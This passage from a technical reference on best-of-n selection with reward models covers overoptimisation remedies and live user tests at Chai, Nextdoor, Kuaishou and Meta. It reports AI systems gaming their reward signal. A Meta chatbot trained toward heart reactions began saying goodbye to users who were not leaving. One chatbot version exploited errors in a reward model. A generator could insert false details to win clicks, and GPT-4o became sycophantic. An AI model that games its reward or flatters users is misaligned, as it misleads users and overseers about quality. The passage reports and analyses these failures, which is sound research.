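Limiting n takes the least compute of the remedies because fewer answers are generated, but it can't do better than the peak of the existing curve. On GSM8K, the best limit would have given 79.3%, compared with 81.1% for the caution penalty at n = 512. The penalty therefore gained about two points but required generating and checking many more answers. Finding the right limit also requires answers of known quality, while the penalty needs them only to choose its weight.

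Softening the choice means sometimes selecting a candidate other than the top one. Soft best-of-n multiplies each candidate's score by a sharpness setting, raises e to that product, and selects each candidate with probability proportional to the result. The four lighthouse stories from the start of this reference scored 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8. With a sharpness of 1, the second story is chosen 41% of the time and the fourth 31% of the time. With a sharpness of 3, the second story is chosen 66% of the time, and with a very high sharpness the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the pool size at random for each prompt and then selects the top candidate. Their algorithm HedgeTune sets the sharpness or pool size using a sample of outputs whose true quality is known.

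Softening reduces the damage from a badly overrated output, but it loses some of the benefit when the verifier is right, and soft best-of-n still requires the developer to generate every candidate. Gui and colleagues compared a limit on n with a soft method based on ranks. Both methods improved accuracy by about 9 points over ordinary best-of-32 on the six combinations that failed their test. Limiting n is therefore the sensible first choice when labelled answers are available.

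Sriraman and Block suggest another variant, which penalises giving any output more than a set multiple of its probability under the generator. They prove that this variant's win rate doesn't decay as n grows.

### Why do general reward models stop helping with personal writing?

A reward model can also stop helping without making the output worse. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write headlines, answers and product explanations for particular users. They used four general reward models to select from up to 64 candidates, then compared the results with text written by or for the same user. For short pieces, the best reward model's gains levelled off by 16 candidates. For long answers, it never beat a single unselected draft. With 64 candidates, it achieved less than 12% of the possible gain on eight of the nine datasets.

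All the candidates were fluent and on topic, so they differed little in the qualities that general reward models measure. Ma and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, with about 3 million parameters, on pools from the same generator. Its selections kept improving as the pool grew, which suggests that the right training data mattered more here than model size.

Ma and colleagues measured success with a version of ROUGE, the kind of word-overlap score that did poorly with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, and trained their small model to predict it. The model also did best on BLEU, another word-overlap score, so it had learned more than the quirks of ROUGE. But the "possible gain" comes from selecting candidates by the score itself, so it must rise with n even if readers notice no improvement. The same candidate scored highest on both ROUGE and BLEU in only 12% to 37% of pools of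 64, so some of that gain is probably accidental word overlap. Ma and colleagues leave a human study to future work.

### Which curves rest on human judgement?

Only one of these curves comes from people's judgements of selected outputs.

| Study | Largest n | Judge of quality | As n grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2,048 | Human labellers | ROUGE peaked early and low, reward models later and higher |
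| Gao and colleagues | 60,000 | Reward model, 6 billion parameters | Rose, then fell |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | Reward model, 70 billion parameters | Peak gain depended on training data |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | 512 | Answer keys | Rose, then fell |
| Gui and colleagues | 256 in mathematics, 32 elsewhere | Answer keys and automatic checks | Clear failures rare, mostly in programming |
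| Ma and colleagues | 64 | Word overlap with reference text | Mostly flat or falling for general reward models |

Stories have no answer key, and a gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement, may share the faults of the reward model that selects the outputs. The only curve that uses human judgements to show how quality changes with the number of candidates dates from 2020 and covers short summaries written by a small model.

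A modern measurement of how human preference for stories changes with the number of candidates would be expensive, mainly because of the cost of generating the stories. Suppose readers compare the best of 64 stories with the best of 1,024 and prefer one of them 52% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 4,900 prompts with one vote each. At the wage and reading speed used earlier, the votes would cost about $4,500, but five million stories would have to be generated.

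## What have live tests with users shown?

Instead of paying readers to compare outputs, a company with many users can randomly assign some of them to a version of its product with a reward model and others to a version without one. These live tests measure differences in behaviour, such as how long people chat or whether they come back. What those differences mean depends on the product.

### Selecting chatbot replies at Chai

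People use the app Chai to chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot with 6 billion parameters generate four replies to each user message, and sent the one that a reward model scored highest. The control group talked to the same chatbot without a reward model and so in effect received a random candidate, which means the difference between the groups is due to selection.

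The training labels for these reward models came from what users did after a reply, not from ratings, and were recorded in a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. One model learned to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would keep the reply rather than press a button to regenerate it, and a third whether the user would continue without regenerating the reply.

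Irvine and colleagues first ran short tests, usually of 12 hours, that measured conversation length. They then ran 30-day tests of the reward models that beat the previous best, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Chai Research, the company behind the app, describes retention on day 30 as its main goal and conversation length as an approximation that is easier to measure. The table gives the results of a 30-day test, relative to using no reward model.

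| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of regenerated replies | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three versions raised retention by well over the published margins of about 4.5 points, but the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. It trailed the combined version by 18 points. Even if the published margins are single standard errors, that gap is almost three times its own standard error.

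Compared with 4 candidates, conversations were 6.9% longer with 8 and 13.6% longer with 16. An artificial delay of one second per reply shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. At that rate, about four more seconds of delay per reply would cancel the advantage of 16 candidates over 4. Irvine and colleagues stayed with 4, partly because of the computing cost.

More training data also helped more than a larger reward model. Ten times as many examples added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5. Selection lengthened conversations by 37% with Chai's own chatbot and by about 33% with Pygmalion, a chatbot that other developers had fine-tuned from the same base model.

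The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some figures should be, so its smaller effects deserve some caution. Irvine and colleagues compared reward models by their live results rather than by offline accuracy. Their tests are good evidence that selecting outputs with a reward model can change what users do, but they don't show whether the model's offline accuracy predicts the size of that change.

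### Choosing email subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails posts to its users and used to take the first few words of the post as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of three alternatives, each compared with always using the first few words. When ChatGPT wrote the subject lines, visits to the site (sessions) fell by 6.5%. When ChatGPT was told to extract the most interesting part of the post instead, sessions fell by 2.8%. Sessions rose by 1% when a reward model chose between ChatGPT's line and the first few words.

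The reward model had learned from about 50,000 comparisons in earlier live tests, in which different users received different subject lines for the same post. The line with the clearly higher click rate counted as the preferred one. The model's offline accuracy was 66.85%, but always choosing the post's first few words would have been right about 60% of the time if the test data resembled the training data, in which ChatGPT's line won only 40% of comparisons.

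Zeng and colleagues report that users preferred ChatGPT's line in 67% of the cases where the reward model chose it, and that the model chose ChatGPT's line in 37% of the cases where that line was better. These figures imply that the reward model chose ChatGPT's line for only about 22% of posts. The model was fairly inaccurate but still useful, because it kept the safe option most of the time.

The size of the benefit depends on what the reward model is compared with, as it did in the rating studies. The reward model did 3.8 points better than ChatGPT's lines alone. Choosing at random between ChatGPT's line and the first few words would presumably have lost about 1.4%, so selection added roughly 2.4 points. But Nextdoor already had the first few words, and its gain over using those was only 1%. Zeng and colleagues don't give margins of error for any of these changes.

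Zeng and colleagues also tried larger pools, and the best of five ChatGPT lines scored 42% higher on average than a single line. But when they tested pools of one, three and five lines with users, they found no clear gain over the original choice between two. They suspect random noise, because the groups in this test did not share stored subject lines. The candidates may also have been too alike, since all five were extracts from the same post and the reward model had made mistakes on very similar lines. The 42% isn't evidence of better subject lines, because the top score rises with any larger pool.

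### Can offline scores pick the winner of a live test?

Two later studies compare offline scores with clicks or opened emails. For *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to choose notifications for the video app Kuaishou, using pairs of notifications for the same video that had different click rates. The larger of two models had an offline accuracy of 73.77% and the smaller one 73.58%, but the smaller one's choices got more clicks from real users. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to predict which model will get more clicks, so a developer shouldn't choose between such close scores without a live test. The result isn't evidence that offline accuracy is misleading.

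The complete system raised the click rate by 14.1% on the notifications it replaced. The system included a new generator as well as the reward model, so selection accounts for only part of the gain.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging test at Meta, in which 50 versions of a promotional email went to 5.1 million people. People wrote 10 of the versions, and a language model wrote the other 40 with guidance from a ranker, a reward model trained on the advertiser's past experiments. The ranker's top-scoring version finished 43rd. None of the ranker's top ten beat the best human-written version, although six of the 50 versions did.

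Lee and colleagues conclude that the ranker is good for drawing up a shortlist, because its top 30 contained five of those six winners. That is weak evidence, since 30 versions chosen at random would contain at least five of the six about 22% of the time. But the ranker had already picked the best of ten drafts for each machine-written version tested, and the drafts it rejected were never sent. The live test therefore shows that the ranker was poor at ranking the drafts it had already selected, but doesn't show how much that selection had helped.

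### Training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions

Two further studies at Meta used a reward model to train the generator rather than to select its replies to users, so they give only indirect evidence about best-of-n.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these reactions. They trained two versions of the chatbot on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted love reactions. The predicted reactions had a small weight in the moderate version and three times that weight in the aggressive one.

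| Version | Average predicted love, change | Live love reactions, change | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | +18% | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | +33% | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Love reactions rose less than predicted in both cases, though the predictions lie within the 95% confidence intervals of 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every message as independent even though one user can send many.

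The aggressive version had visibly learned to exploit the reward model. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The chatbot began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, in some conversations after every message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version did not repeatedly say goodbye, so some of its gain may reflect a tone that users liked.

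Before this training, Han and colleagues had checked whether the reward model could predict the live results of ten earlier chatbots that were not trained for love reactions. They averaged its scores for each chatbot over the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in love reactions (95% confidence interval about 0.80 to 0.99). This is strong evidence that an offline score can predict user behaviour when comparing whole models, but weaker evidence about best-of-n, which doesn't benefit from such averaging.

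### What went wrong with CharacterFlywheel's version 12?

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained each version using reward models that had learned mostly from annotators' preferences.

Tests before the public launch compared new versions with their predecessors. The reward model predicted win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% for the new versions, but the rates from human ratings were only 50.2% to 52.5%. The predictions were in the right direction but too high. Rater error explains part of the gap. If raters identify the better reply 84% of the time, as assumed earlier for summaries, the predicted range would shrink to about 52.4% to 55.2%. That is still above what people reported, though ratings of casual chat may be noisier than ratings of summaries.

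After the launch, Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day live test of each new version. They measured engagement breadth (roughly how many days in the week a user was active) and engagement depth (the amount of activity among users who were active at all). Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 had a predicted win rate of 70.7%, the highest so far, but breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

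The problem had already shown in a second reward model's scores. The 70.7% came from a reward model trained on conversations with the public. The second, trained on conversations with staff and contractors, gave version 12 a win rate of 43.7%, so it usually scored the previous version higher. A real improvement should raise both scores. When only one rises, the generator has probably learned to exploit errors in that reward model that the other doesn't share.

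Nie and colleagues now treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning of overoptimisation. They also keep predicted win rates below 65%, with 60% as the target. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. Version 14 gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. The rule is sensible, but the exact limit is based on one failure among eight public releases.

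The 65% limit can't be applied to best-of-n, because with four candidates the predicted win rate over a new reply is 80% regardless of the reward model's quality. Disagreement with a second reward model is a more useful warning for a developer who selects outputs, because it doesn't automatically increase with the number of candidates.

CharacterFlywheel also provides rare data on how quickly offline accuracy goes out of date. Annotators compared replies in batches collected over several months. In stored conversations, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. When annotators chatted with the character themselves, its accuracy dropped from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, which is chance. The annotation guidelines barely changed, so more likely causes are new versions of the chatbot and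 new kinds of conversation. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to 72% to 74% for stored conversations and 63% to 67% for live ones.

These labels came from people, unlike those in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but the results show the same loss of reward model accuracy on unfamiliar outputs. A developer who updates the generator should therefore measure the reward model's accuracy again, even if the product and its users stay the same.

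### Does engagement measure quality?

The best argument for measuring engagement is that users act for themselves. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. Someone who returns to an app after 30 days has chosen to spend time on it without being told to. Irvine and colleagues argue, reasonably for an app like Chai, that a chatbot for casual conversation exists to entertain, so engagement is close to the goal itself.

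Higher activity is a much less convincing sign of better answers in products that people use to get something done. Fewer messages would count as a failure on Chai, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) interprets less rewording of searches in a live test on the social platform RedNote as a sign that the first answer was good enough.

Clicks have a similar problem. In one of Nextdoor's tests, the subject line "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got 44% fewer clicks than one that broke off in the middle of a sentence about a petition. Zeng and colleagues blame the marketing tone of ChatGPT's version. But readers may also have clicked on the unfinished line because it didn't tell them what the petition was about.

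Bie and colleagues saw a related danger at Kuaishou. Celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, and when they trained the generator with reinforcement learning, it could learn to include such details even if they weren't in the video. The team therefore used the reward model only for selection, which can't create false claims but can still favour a candidate that already contains one.

Short tests can also reward replies that please people at the time. OpenAI found that a 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users in live tests seemed to like the model. The company believes that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, probably contributed to the problem.

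Longer-term measures such as retention are harder to raise with flattery or a misleading headline, but a person may still return out of habit or loneliness without being better off. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, concedes that retention may not match what is of interest and also measures the average time users spend, which is open to the same objection.

The connection between quick signals and retention can also be very weak. Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that got a love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. But a 28% rise in love reactions takes that share from 0.1% to about 0.128%. Even if love reactions caused people to return, that change would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

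Developers still have good reason to want quick measures, which let them run many more experiments. Chai's founder told Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, that the company had cut its feedback loop from 30 days to about three hours. But Chai's own 2023 results show that a quick measure can rank reward models differently from retention. Developers should rely on a quick measure only after it has correctly predicted the results of several long tests.

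### What does randomisation settle?

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the test starts. If users with the reward model stay longer, the cause is the reward model and not the season, the news or a different mix of users. A live test also captures effects that raters comparing two isolated replies would miss. For example, a warm goodbye may look like the better reply until the full conversation shows that it came too early. Slow replies also affect users but not raters who read stored text.

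Randomisation can't establish why behaviour changed or whether the change is good. Some measures also weaken the comparison between groups. Engagement depth, for example, covers only active users, so a chatbot that brings back many casual users could lower average depth without making anyone chat less. This probably didn't happen with version 12, because its breadth hardly changed.

A subtler difficulty is that users adapt to the model they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two models that help people write emails. Both produce a usable first draft 90% of the time, but the better model's drafts are excellent much more often. Impressed users then bring it harder tasks, such as a delicate message about a team's direction, while users of the other model stick to routine requests. On the second request, the better model succeeds 72% of the time and the worse one 83%.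 Over both requests, the worse model wins the live test with a success rate of 87% to the better model's 81%, although it is no better at any kind of task.

A rating study avoids this problem because both outputs answer the same prompt. Li recommends that companies running live tests also report which tasks users brought and how well each model did on each kind. For best-of-n, a developer could also randomise by message instead of by user, sending either the selected reply or a random candidate from the same pool. The two kinds of reply would then follow similar conversations on average, so comparing what users did next would show the immediate effect of selection. Measuring retention would still require keeping each user in one group for the whole test.
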